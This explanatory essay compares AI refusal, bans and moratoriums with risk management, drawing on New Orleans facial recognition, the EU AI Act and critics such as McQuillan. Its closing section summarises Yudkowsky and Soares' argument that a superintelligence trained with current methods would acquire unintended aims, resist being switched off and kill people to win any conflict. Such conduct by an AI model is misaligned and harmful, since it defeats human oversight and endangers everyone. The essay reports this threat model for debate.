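# Refusing to Build Some AI and Dismantling Concentrated Power, or Managing the Risks

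## What refusal, risk management and concentrated power mean

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), refusal is the view that nobody should build certain AI systems, however well their builders manage the risks. Refusers often also want governments to dismantle concentrated power, which is the control of AI's computing, data, money and political influence by a few companies, or by companies and a state together. Both demands conflict with risk management, the dominant approach to governing AI. In this approach, a company or regulator identifies the harms a system might do, estimates how likely and severe they are, and reduces them to a level it accepts.

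The positions are easiest to tell apart in a single case. Many American police forces use facial recognition after a crime to put a name to a face in a photograph. Live facial recognition instead compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watch list and sends an alert when one matches. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), New Orleans was the first American city known to have a live network, and a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, built it. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the group in 2009 and added live recognition in 2022. By December 2025, about 200 of its more than 5,000 cameras could recognize faces live, and they searched for roughly 250 people on the group's "hot lists".

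In spring 2025 the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts to her officers because she thought they might break a city ordinance. The Washington Post then made the programme widely known, and the city council had to decide what it wanted.

One answer was an ordinance, proposed by a New Orleans council member, that would have let police work with outside providers of facial recognition, subject to rules and reporting. Critics quoted by Biometric Update, a trade publication, wanted audit logs, a way to appeal, minimum confidence levels for a match, and limits on use at protests. The council member withdrew the proposal in August 2025, and his mayoral campaign said it needed "further study on impacts", according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

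The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) rejected live face recognition outright. Writing for the ACLU in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) argued that once a city accepts the infrastructure, someone will inevitably abuse it. If he is right, audit logs do not help much, because the danger comes from future users whom today's logs do not constrain.

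Kirkpatrick regards live recognition as a valuable policing tool and supports a system that the city would run itself. She objects to a private group having the power to set the terms, and told NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana replied that public ownership would not solve the problem, because state or federal agencies could take over a network the city had built.

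None of the three answers prevailed. The council never endorsed the arrangement, but officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025, according to emails that a privacy researcher obtained and Stanley published. Stanley presumes the practice continued into 2026 but says he has no proof.

Funders, like vendors, can set terms. The US Justice Department's Model Cities Initiative offers local governments $300 million for high-tech policing, on conditions that include cooperating with federal deportation efforts. New Orleans, which is short of money, considered applying but announced on 31 August 2026 that it would not (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*).

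### Where a "no" can fall

An AI system begins when someone proposes using one to solve a problem. Developers then collect and label data and train a model on it, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. They test the result and release it, and people use it. A decision to stop can come at any of these stages, and there are several examples in the history of facial recognition. The European Union intervenes at the data stage by forbidding companies to scrape faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras to build recognition databases. Chicago and Detroit invested in technology similar to Project NOLA's but never switched it on, Stanley reports. Tampa, Florida, ran live recognition on its streets in 2001. Police logs showed many errors and no correct identifications of people in the police database, and the department admitted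 that it had stopped using the software months before.

Two terms cover such decisions when an organisation takes them about its own system. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, define non-development as a decision not to build a proposed system, and abandonment as a decision to stop building or using one, before or after release. Neither term implies a motive. Chappidi and Singh reviewed about 160 academic papers, civil society documents and industry sources and sorted the reasons they found into six groups:

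- ethical concerns, such as discrimination or loss of privacy
- feedback or resistance from employees, users, activists and others
- technical trouble during development, such as too little data or poor performance
- changes of priority or weak support inside the organisation
- shortages of money, skill or computing power
- legal worries, including liability

Only the first group and some of the second resemble what refusers argue. A hospital that abandons a diagnostic tool because it cannot label enough scans is not taking a view on whether such tools should exist. Chappidi and Singh also treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself, because it can protect people from a broken system or deprive them of a useful one.

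Governments can also impose bans or moratoriums. A ban is a legal prohibition on building, selling or using a kind of system, with no end date. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt, usually to allow time for study or new rules. News reports use the terms interchangeably. In February 2026 residents of Milwaukee packed a hearing on police use of facial recognition, which the company Biometrica had offered in exchange for 2.5 million jail and booking photographs. Within a day the police chief prohibited its use. CBS 58's *Milwaukee police ban facial recognition technology after community pushback* called the order a moratorium and a ban in the same sentence. Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026) reports that the department kept drafting a policy and promised only not to use the technology until the policy was finished.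 The order is therefore a moratorium, and a fragile one because it rests on a directive from the chief.

A customer's decision not to buy has a narrower effect than either. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the council of Albany, California, rejected a contract with Motorola for automatic licence-plate readers, just as its contract with Flock Safety was about to expire. Albany lost its cameras, but both companies could still sell to other cities. A few weeks earlier, Oklahoma City had renewed its own Flock contract despite widespread opposition from residents, and had imposed oversight on the company for the first time, according to *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (Smothers, 2026).

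Engineers also use "refusal" in an unrelated sense, to mean a chatbot declining a request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon. This is a safeguard in a system that a company has already built and released, so it belongs to risk management.

### Risk management and its main forms

A live camera network illustrates the steps, using invented numbers. Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000 to the watch list, so police receive five false alerts a day. The harm is a wrongful stop or arrest, which is likely in any given month and sometimes severe. The operator can require a closer match before the software sends an alert, which cuts false alerts but misses more wanted people. It can also have an officer compare the two faces before anyone acts. Perhaps one false alert a week still gets through. Somebody has to decide whether to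 accept this residual risk, the risk left after the safeguards.

An average risk figure for facial recognition hides who bears the risk. At a hearing in Milwaukee, Nadiyah Johnson, who runs a local technology organisation, cited federal tests in which false matches were as much as 10 to 100 times more frequent for Black people. A risk calculation also leaves out the objection that police should not track people through a city at all, even with perfect software.

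In the United States, the best-known general version of this procedure is the AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*), published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and habits. "Map" means establishing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means ranking them and acting on them. Governing applies across the whole organisation, while the other three functions can be fitted to particular systems and stages. The work is supposed to continue throughout a system's life and involve people inside and outside the organisation.

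The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and an example of risk regulation: law that requires or structures risk management. It sorts AI systems into four tiers. At the top are practices whose risk the legislators judged unacceptable, and these the Act simply prohibits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
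- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images for facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

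The eighth entry covers alerts like those Project NOLA sent to the New Orleans police, although the Act allows narrow exceptions, such as a search for a kidnapping victim. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The next tier is high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, scores exams or decides on credit, and many uses of facial recognition that the Act does not prohibit. Their makers may sell them after meeting requirements such as testing and documentation. Systems in the tier below have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The great majority of systems fall in the lowest tier, which the Act leaves alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose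 models, such as those behind chatbots, and vary with the models' capabilities.

Banning a practice took only a paragraph of the EU's AI Act, but the rules for managing high-risk AI have taken years of committee work and do not yet apply. The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed these rules through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. One reason was that Europe's standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that tell companies how to comply.

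AI companies also write their own frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, followed by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and, in 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In their basic design, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, tests its models for that capability, and sets out the safeguards it will apply if a model has it.

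An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compares government frameworks on both sides of the Atlantic. It finds that they rely on the same tools, namely impact assessments, audits, registration and monitoring after release, and generally leave the work to the organisations that develop or deploy the systems. The essay contrasts this approach with rules that fix in advance what a company must do or achieve. The plainest of these is a bright-line rule, which forbids a practice outright instead of weighing harms and benefits case by case. The AI Act combines the two approaches, with bright-line bans in its top tier. Refusers object that the rules below that tier all start from a system somebody already intends to build.

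### Who controls the industry

AI products depend on several layers of industry. The bottom layer is chips, the specialised processors that train and run models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI developers buy, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with the chips and rent out the computing power. Model developers train general-purpose models on computing power they rent or own. Application companies then build the models into products such as coding assistants, search engines and police software. This top layer has the most companies, because a small firm can pay for access to someone else's model instead of training its own.

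The model layer has far fewer companies, and they are closely tied to the cloud layer. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, named Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the key players. Microsoft had backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had backed Anthropic, so both apparent newcomers depended on companies that already dominated computing. Investors at the time valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The list includes only American companies, omitting Mistral of France and the Chinese developers. Google operates at every level. It designs chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own search engine and office software.

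AI Now attributes this pattern to scale. From about 2012, researchers found they could substantially improve models by using existing methods with more data and computing power. Companies that already had both quickly hired the people who knew how to use them. On this account, the technology's direction and the industry's structure reinforce each other, because developing AI through scale favours companies that are already large.

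An organisation can control a particular system without controlling a market. Project NOLA is tiny compared with Microsoft, but it decided whose faces went on the watch list in one city.

### Two separate claims

Some people want certain AI systems never to exist but do not object to the size of the companies that make the rest, while others welcome those systems but object to who owns them. There are also people who hold both objections and people who hold neither, which makes four positions in all.

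| | Challenges who holds the power | Does not challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| **Would refuse some systems** | AI Now Institute: reject the industry's push for large-scale AI and break its hold on public life | EU legislators, in the AI Act: prohibit nine practices, with no measure to split up companies |
| **Would build them, with safeguards** | Anne Kirkpatrick, New Orleans police: live facial recognition, but under city control | Bryan Lagarde, Project NOLA: live facial recognition under private control |

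The two New Orleans entries are small-scale examples of their positions. Kirkpatrick objects to one private operator and, unlike some antitrust reformers, has not proposed breaking up the technology giants. Lagarde denies that he has concentrated power and argues that his network is more accountable than a government's would be, because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. People walking past the cameras do not have that choice. The EU entry covers only the AI Act because the EU pursues large technology companies through separate competition law.

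AI Now would object to separating refusal from dismantling concentrated power. "We can't fight tech oligarchy without rejecting the current industry trajectory", its report argues, because the biggest companies now extend their power through large-scale AI. This causal claim could be true even though the two positions are logically independent. It could also be wrong, since a government might break up the companies and find their successors building the same systems, or prohibit a handful of systems and leave the companies as strong as before.

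## The case that some AI systems should never be built

Refusers agree that no safeguard could make some AI systems acceptable, but they disagree about which ones. The narrowest position rejects only particular uses. Someone who holds it might oppose police use of facial recognition but accept a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it. A wider position rejects a whole class of system, such as all facial recognition or all software that is supposed to read emotions, whoever runs it. The widest rejects all large-scale AI, including the models behind chatbots.

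An argument that succeeds at one of these scopes may fail at a broader one. Evidence that the police abuse face searches gives little reason to ban phones that recognize faces, and none to stop a laboratory from predicting the shapes of proteins. Refusers rely on five main arguments, about a system's purpose, whether it can measure what it is said to measure, the limits of correcting bias, the consent of the people affected, and the politics of scale.

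### Accuracy can make a system more dangerous

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of robbery in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for nearly 30 hours. Facial recognition software had wrongly linked him to the crime. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) argue that the obvious remedy, better software, might be worse.

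They argue that facial recognition gives police a cheap way to identify anyone in public, from a distance and without that person's knowledge. People in power will use such a tool against lawful conduct, including protest, and the more accurate it becomes, the more often those people will want to use it. Improving accuracy therefore reduces wrongful arrests but increases the tool's use against lawful conduct. They conclude that the police should not have it at all. Williams similarly said that even if the technology became accurate, he did not want his daughters' faces in a government database, or officers at the door because a camera had recorded them at a protest.

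The arithmetic of watch lists gives some support to the claim about accuracy. Suppose the invented camera network described earlier, which produces five false alerts a day, has 250 people on its watch list. If false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list, a list of 25,000 people would produce 500 a day, far more than officers could check. Software that makes a hundredth as many errors would bring the number back to five, so the operator could watch a hundred times as many people with no more false alerts than before.

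Police have long kept fingerprints without causing as much alarm, but Selinger and Hartzog see several ways in which facial recognition differs. Taking a fingerprint usually requires contact, whereas a camera can capture a whole crowd. People who hide their faces attract more suspicion than people who cover their hands. In 2020 the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, including driving licence and passport pictures, but only 145 million fingerprint records. American law offered little protection, because the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches had historically not covered what people expose in public. The Supreme Court had begun to qualify that view in 2018, but Congress had set no limits on the government's use of facial recognition.

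The argument depends on a prediction that legal limits would fail. Wiretaps can also be abused, yet American law permits them under a judge's supervision. Selinger and Hartzog complain that no comparable federal rules exist for facial recognition, but a defender can answer that Congress should write some. A strict warrant requirement might let police search for a kidnapped child without letting them identify everyone at a march. Refusers have to show that even such a rule would fail. New Orleans officers kept sending photographs to Project NOLA despite a city ordinance, which supports the refusers' case, but this is only one city, and its ordinance was weaker than a warrant requirement.

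The argument so far is against police use. To extend it to all facial recognition, refusers add that harmless uses accustom people to the technology. Hartzog and Selinger's earlier essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, describes the technology's attractions, such as doing without passwords or instantly finding photographs of one's children at summer camp, and compares it to the Trojan horse. Hartzog's *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* develops the point by arguing that facial recognition removes obscurity, the everyday protection people have because strangers cannot easily find out who they are. Harmless uses accustom people to losing this protection, and the law does not protect it. If that is right, a ban on police use alone would not stop people from getting used to facial recognition elsewhere. It is plausible that unlocking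 a phone with one's face makes street surveillance easier to accept, but this is a psychological claim that needs its own evidence.

Stark (2019) argues in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* that the technique itself is harmful. A facial recognition system turns each face into numbers and compares them with those in a database. Stark, then at Microsoft's research arm, argues that measuring and ranking bodies is how societies have long produced racial categories that biology does not support. He thinks even a technically perfect system would push a society towards racism. He compares the technology to plutonium, which is toxic because of its structure, whatever its makers intend, and has only a few tightly controlled uses, such as powering space probes. He would consider similarly narrow exceptions for facial recognition, such as an aid for people with impaired sight.

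Stark's argument moves quickly from measuring a face to ranking groups of people. He grants that abstracting features from a person is not always racist. A phone that compares its owner's face with a stored scan calculates one similarity score without assigning the owner to any group. Some of his examples involve categories that a company chose to add. In 2017 FaceApp, a photo-editing app, offered a "Hot" filter that lightened skin, and it later released filters labelled "Asian, Black, Caucasian and Indian". A competitor could build a similar app without those filters.

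His other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that we shouldn't accept the dangers of this method where another way of confirming identity works just as well. He compares it to heating homes with plutonium. Here he is weighing risks against benefits, so support for a near-total ban doesn't have to come from a refusal to weigh them.

### Some predictions have nothing to measure

In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to predict criminality from a photograph of a face "with no racial bias". A model trained to do this would need photographs labelled by whether the police had arrested the person or the courts had convicted them, so people whose crimes nobody detected would be labelled innocent. The model might learn to reproduce the justice system's choices, or merely to tell a police photograph from a passport photograph, and in either case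 its output would not show what the person had done or would do.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call such tasks conceptually impossible, meaning that the data has no plausible connection to what the system is supposed to predict. They put software that reads emotions from faces in the same category. They quote legal scholars who object that its vendors rely on oversimplified lists of emotions and wrongly assume that expressions mean the same thing in every culture.

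The argument against building a system that cannot measure its target is that it has no benefit for its stated purpose, so nothing justifies the harm it does. An employer might still find a bogus emotion detector useful as an excuse to fire someone, but a regulator has no reason to count that as a benefit.

Most AI failures do not show that a type of system should never be built. Raji and colleagues studied 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology led to a reported harm. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear after release, and false or misleading claims by vendors. Michigan's MIDAS system, for example, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One claimant, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. These errors are a reason to shut MIDAS down,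 but they do not show that software could never detect benefit fraud, which can leave traces in payment records.

Finding a failure does not ensure that anyone acts on it. New York's transit authority continued its facial recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%. Raji and colleagues want officials to ask whether a product works before they discuss whether it is fair or easy to explain. Refusers can use this argument, but Raji and colleagues are not refusers in general, since their remedies are mainly ordinary accountability measures.

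The argument that a type of AI system cannot do what it is meant to do applies to every system of that type, whoever uses it. The EU's AI Act prohibits emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, which makes sense if the concern is the imbalance of power between bosses and workers or teachers and pupils. But if the software cannot read emotions at all, it is no more useful to a border guard than to a teacher.

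Emotion recognition is a less clear case than criminality. Software can detect a smile, which is weak evidence of a person's mood. A vendor who promised only to count smiles would escape the objection. Raji and colleagues concede that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and that critics may therefore also need evidence of more ordinary failures.

### Correcting bias can leave out the decision to build

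Audits of hiring software can be careful and still miss the main question, which is whether the software can identify good employees. According to Raji and colleagues, the audits rarely mention this and focus on a fairness test known as the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. If the software shortlists half of the men who apply, it should shortlist at least 40% of the women. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would normally pass, even though it has no way to identify good employees.

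In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Powles and Nissenbaum argued that academics and companies had seized on fairness because engineers could express it mathematically, and that this had narrowed the imagination of lawyers and journalists too. Bias, in their view, is a social problem that automation cannot fix. Zajko, a sociologist, similarly argues in *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) that anyone worried about biased AI should begin with the ways society continually reproduces inequality.

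Powles and Nissenbaum's main example is facial recognition that works badly on women of colour because few of them appear in the training data or among the designers. A company can collect more photographs and hire more diverse staff. If that works, the new designers will have helped perfect a surveillance tool, and women of colour will be as easy to track as everyone else. Powles and Nissenbaum therefore want to ask first whether anyone should build these systems at all, which ones deserve to exist and who decides, as quoted in cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*. They also want some means of stopping any automated system that does great harm to society.

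This argument shows that a fair system may still be bad, but not which systems are bad. To support any refusal, narrow or broad, Powles and Nissenbaum need a further reason, such as the claim that surveillance is wrong.

Work on bias has not always distracted people from refusing a technology. In Milwaukee, a speaker cited federal figures on racial differences in false matches at the hearing held before the police chief prohibited facial recognition. In 2020, after years of criticism, much of it about racial bias, IBM left the facial recognition business and Amazon stopped selling its system to police for a year. Joy Buolamwini, who documented the poor performance of commercial systems on darker-skinned women, founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which now also objects to the technology's purpose. The League says on its *Facial recognition technology* page that the risks of face surveillance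 grow as it becomes more accurate.

Engineers who stay to fix a system also reply that if they leave, someone less careful will build it. An essay in the British magazine Prospect describes the same dispute in architecture. The architect Raphael Sperry wanted his profession to refuse to design execution chambers and cells for prolonged solitary confinement. Critics worried that architects with fewer scruples would take the work, but Sperry's side eventually won. The essay's account of the dilemma in AI comes from Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She was working with a team that hoped to improve algorithms that advise courts on whether to release defendants before trial.

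Engineers could harm defendants by building a less biased pretrial algorithm or by refusing to build one. The algorithm might send some people home this year who would otherwise wait in jail, but it might also help pretrial detention last by making it look scientific. Architects belong to a licensed profession with shared rules, whereas a company can simply replace a programmer who refuses. A lone engineer's refusal is therefore less likely to stop a system than a profession's. Either way, experts are making the decision on behalf of the defendants.

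### Consent requires the option to say no

The tenant-screening company RealPage wrongly reported that Davone Jackson had an arrest record. The error kept him out of low-income housing, and he spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Raji and colleagues present this as an example of a system that did not work, but it also illustrates a lack of consent. An estimated nine in ten American landlords use automated reports of this kind, so someone who declined to be screened would have very few homes to choose from.

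The *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (Cifor, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) sets out a general position in ten refusals, each paired with a commitment. Ten scholars wrote it after a workshop at the University of Michigan, drawing on Black, Indigenous, queer and other feminist traditions that treat refusal as a way of opening up alternatives. In one refusal, the signatories reject "coercive permissions" and commit to making "no" a real option in every online dealing with data-driven products. In another, they reject the assumption that risk and harm mean the same thing for everyone, everywhere, which directly challenges any risk assessment that reports a single average.

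The argument starts from the premise that an organisation needs people's agreement before it subjects them to a system that can seriously harm them. Agreement counts only if they could have refused without intolerable consequences. Tenants, defendants and people walking past a police camera usually cannot, so they are entitled to reject the system together before anyone builds it, without first proving that it is inaccurate. The Manifest-No still supports data work with minority communities on terms those communities accept, and it calls for deleting data that no longer serves the people it describes.

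Abolitionists reach the same conclusion about police technology for a different reason. They want societies to rely less on police and prisons, and eventually to replace them, so they don't want to make either more efficient. The Coalition for Critical Technology, which organised an open letter against the Harrisburg paper, refers to a "tech to prison pipeline".

One example is ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system with microphones every few blocks that pick up loud bangs. Software classifies each bang as a shot or not, and a human analyst decides whether to send police. The officers then arrive expecting someone who has just fired a gun. McQuillan (2022), in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, links such encounters to the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom Chicago police shot. McQuillan says Toledo was complying with their instructions when they shot him. Better detection would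 reduce wasted trips but would not change what the officers expect when they arrive.

The difficulty with the consent argument is deciding who speaks for the people affected. A man whom police stop repeatedly may live on the same street as a woman whose son was shot there, and the two may want opposite things. The people who attend a council hearing are not a representative sample of either group. Democracies also impose many systems, from taxes to courts, on people who object. The argument therefore supports giving communities a binding vote better than it supports giving each person a veto.

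The need for consent can justify refusing a particular use of AI in a town that votes against it, but the next town may vote to allow it. It justifies refusing a whole class of system only where nobody can give meaningful consent. Live facial recognition in a public street comes closest to meeting that condition, because the operator would have to ask everyone who walked past.

### McQuillan's case against large-scale AI

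Dan McQuillan goes further than any of these critics. He teaches computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, and has a doctorate in particle physics. He opens his book *Resisting AI* (2022) by saying that it is about "how and why we should resist the introduction of artificial intelligence". In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Is an Anti-Fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, he said that his critique covers everything built on neural networks, including the software that predicts how proteins fold.

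McQuillan starts from the point that a neural network finds correlations in a mass of examples, and that nobody can say exactly why it picked out one person as a risk. A government or company that acts on the network's output can then exclude someone without giving a reason they could contest. He calls this an "algorithmic state of exception", borrowing a term for the suspension of law in an emergency, because the decision has the force of law but the person it affects has none of the law's protections.

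NarxCare, a database for American doctors and pharmacies, is one of his main cases. It searches medical and other records and gives each patient a score for the risk of an opioid overdose. Vets sometimes write a dog's opioid prescription in the owner's name, and the system has counted these prescriptions against the owner. As a result, hospitals and doctors have denied painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. The system has also treated past sexual abuse as a sign of likely addiction, so victims can lose access to treatment. Many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult databases of this kind.

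McQuillan finds a similar pattern in SyRI, a Dutch system that compared people with profiles of past fraudsters to draw up lists of suspects. High water use, for instance, might suggest that someone claiming a single person's benefit was living with a partner. The authorities used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. He thinks the fashion for algorithmic ethics diverts attention from how technical procedure is replacing democratic debate in this way.

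These cases concern AI in public administration. McQuillan's *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* extends the argument to large-scale AI in general by adding the premise that AI depends on scale, because it needs enormous quantities of data, computing power and energy. It argues that only large, centralised institutions can supply these, and only by taking electricity and water that other people need. On this view, new owners or safeguards cannot change the technology's politics, because it would still need scale. He therefore dismisses Europe's hope of building its own "sovereign" AI, and *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (McQuillan, 2026) argues that such projects help an emerging technofascism. McQuillan also dismisses risk management, criticising "the timid idea of AI governance" for accepting in advance what people are already being subjected to.

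His alternative is "decomputing", which he defines as a combination of degrowth and critical technopolitics. Degrowth is the view that societies should stop treating economic growth as their overriding aim and reorganise around sustainable well-being. Critical technopolitics treats every technology as a political arrangement that people can contest. Decomputing would mean no more giant AI data centres. It would also mean "de-automatisation", McQuillan's term for taking decisions back from mechanical procedures, including those that human officials follow. Workers' and people's councils would judge each technology by asking, for example, how it affects relations between people. This test comes from work on "convivial" tools begun by the social critic Ivan Illich.

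McQuillan's September 2026 preprint, *Beyond AI*, presents decomputing as a programme for people whose everyday infrastructure is already breaking down. He argues that they could reclaim essential services even while the wider system collapses, and he draws on largely forgotten British work in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to make this plausible. He also treats AI as a symptom of deeper contradictions in the economy and politics. His position therefore differs from a simple demand not to build AI, since on this view stopping AI would leave the underlying cause in place.

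Stürmer and Carrigan, who reviewed *Resisting AI* for the London School of Economics, praised its clear explanations of machine learning but found them disconnected from its political analysis. They thought that much of the book repeats older criticisms of bureaucracy and that its link between AI and fascism is tenuous. They found its alternatives "frustratingly metaphysical" and summarized its advice as "Don't do it", although they allowed that this advice might be right.

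In a review of *Resisting AI*, Schneider was more sympathetic to the aim of abolition but doubted the means. Schneider wrote that popular assemblies of the kind McQuillan favours have a "tragically meager" recent record, and that a conventional trade union, the Writers Guild of America, had come closest to a major victory over corporate AI. McQuillan told Hendrix that many critics had asked him for a detailed plan, but that he had meant only to describe a general pattern.

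The complaint about technical analysis matters most for the breadth of McQuillan's conclusion. He rejects neural networks in general, but neither his argument about exclusion nor his argument about scale covers them all. The first applies to software that sorts people, such as NarxCare, but not to software that predicts protein structures. The second applies to giant data centres, but a small neural network can run on a phone. He also wrongly attributes protein-structure prediction to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold mainly on protein structures that scientists had already worked out.

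The linguist Emily Bender, also a critic of the industry, argues that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing label for separate systems, each built for its own purpose. According to Bender (2026), grouping protein folding with chess and chatbots creates the illusion of a single flexible technology. If she is right, it makes little sense to accept or reject AI as a whole. Her argument is stronger for protein folding systems than for chatbots, since a single chatbot now does many jobs. McQuillan could still oppose the largest general-purpose models, a narrower category than all AI.

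### What changes when the systems work

McQuillan also argues that AI is not much use. In March 2025 he told Hendrix that the idea of language models doing anybody's job, or even improving anybody's work, seemed "pretty dumb". Many people who refuse AI have relied on some version of this claim, because if AI is of little use, refusing it seems to sacrifice nothing.

The claim that AI does not work fails as a general reason to refuse to build it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents match or beat a human professional on real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. AI systems other than chatbots have also produced useful results. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts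 that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

The older criticism still holds for systems that predict crime from faces. Air pressure and sea temperature affect a hurricane's path, and forecasters learn within days whether a model's prediction was right. A photograph of a face contains no such information about future crime, so a more capable model could not find it. Arrest records are not an independent test of the predictions, because they reflect the same police decisions that shaped the training data.

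The arguments from purpose, consent and power do not depend on AI failing. Greater capability makes the purpose argument more pressing, since an accurate surveillance system can follow more people. The consent argument still applies when a tenant's screening report is correct, because the tenant could not refuse the screening. The concentration of computing power that worries McQuillan may even grow if models are valuable enough to justify more data centres.

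However, refusing to build AI now means giving up more. Coastal towns would lose a day of reliable warning if the hurricane model were abandoned, whereas the public would lose nothing if a criminality detector were. People who object to particular uses or classes of system can avoid most of this loss by not opposing the forecasts. McQuillan cannot, because his refusal covers so much of AI. In September 2026 he still wrote that AI is unable to deliver on its promises. Some of the industry's promises may well prove empty, but his case would be stronger if he granted the benefits and argued that they are not worth the damage.

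Some people who share the refusers' fears think it is too late for any such argument. Cecile (2026), a programmer who thinks AI risks terrible harm, argues in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* that people can neither uninvent AI nor boycott it out of existence, and should prepare for a world that contains it. This is an objection to refusal as a strategy, but it does not settle whether building a particular system is wrong, since a person can be wrong to build something that others would have built anyway.

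Other refusers object to AI because they expect it to work extremely well and fear that humans will lose control of it. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called such worries "extremely premature", arguing that they rested on the assumption that the industry could make AI carry out any clearly stated goal. The advances that have undermined McQuillan's claim that AI is useless also make this dismissal harder to defend.

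## The case for not building superintelligent AI

Superintelligence means AI that can significantly outperform every human at essentially every mental task. No such system exists, but many leading AI companies say they intend to build one within a decade. Most people who want to stop them accept software that predicts hurricanes or protein structures, but object to superintelligence because nobody knows how to keep it under control. Many would drop the objection if somebody learned how. Selinger and Hartzog's objection to police facial recognition, by contrast, grows stronger as the technology improves.

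### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known version of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI spent years on the alignment problem, the problem of how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve it, "or even try very hard" (Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). He and Soares mean the book's title literally, but with two conditions that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025) spells out. The prediction applies if somebody builds a superintelligence in roughly today's circumstances and with methods similar to today's.

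The argument begins with the fact that developers train AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from a model's billions of internal numbers what it is aiming at. Training on difficult tasks also rewards systems for getting round obstacles, so they come to act as if they wanted things. They can do this without feelings, as a chess program does when it defends its queen.

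Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that these aims will differ from what the developers intended. They draw an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might pursue something that only accompanied helpfulness during training, and might find a strange way to get it once it had more options.

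A superintelligence with such aims could have reasons to kill people even if it did not hate them. People might switch it off or build a rival, and they take up land and energy that it could use for other purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win any conflict because it would plan better than its opponents.

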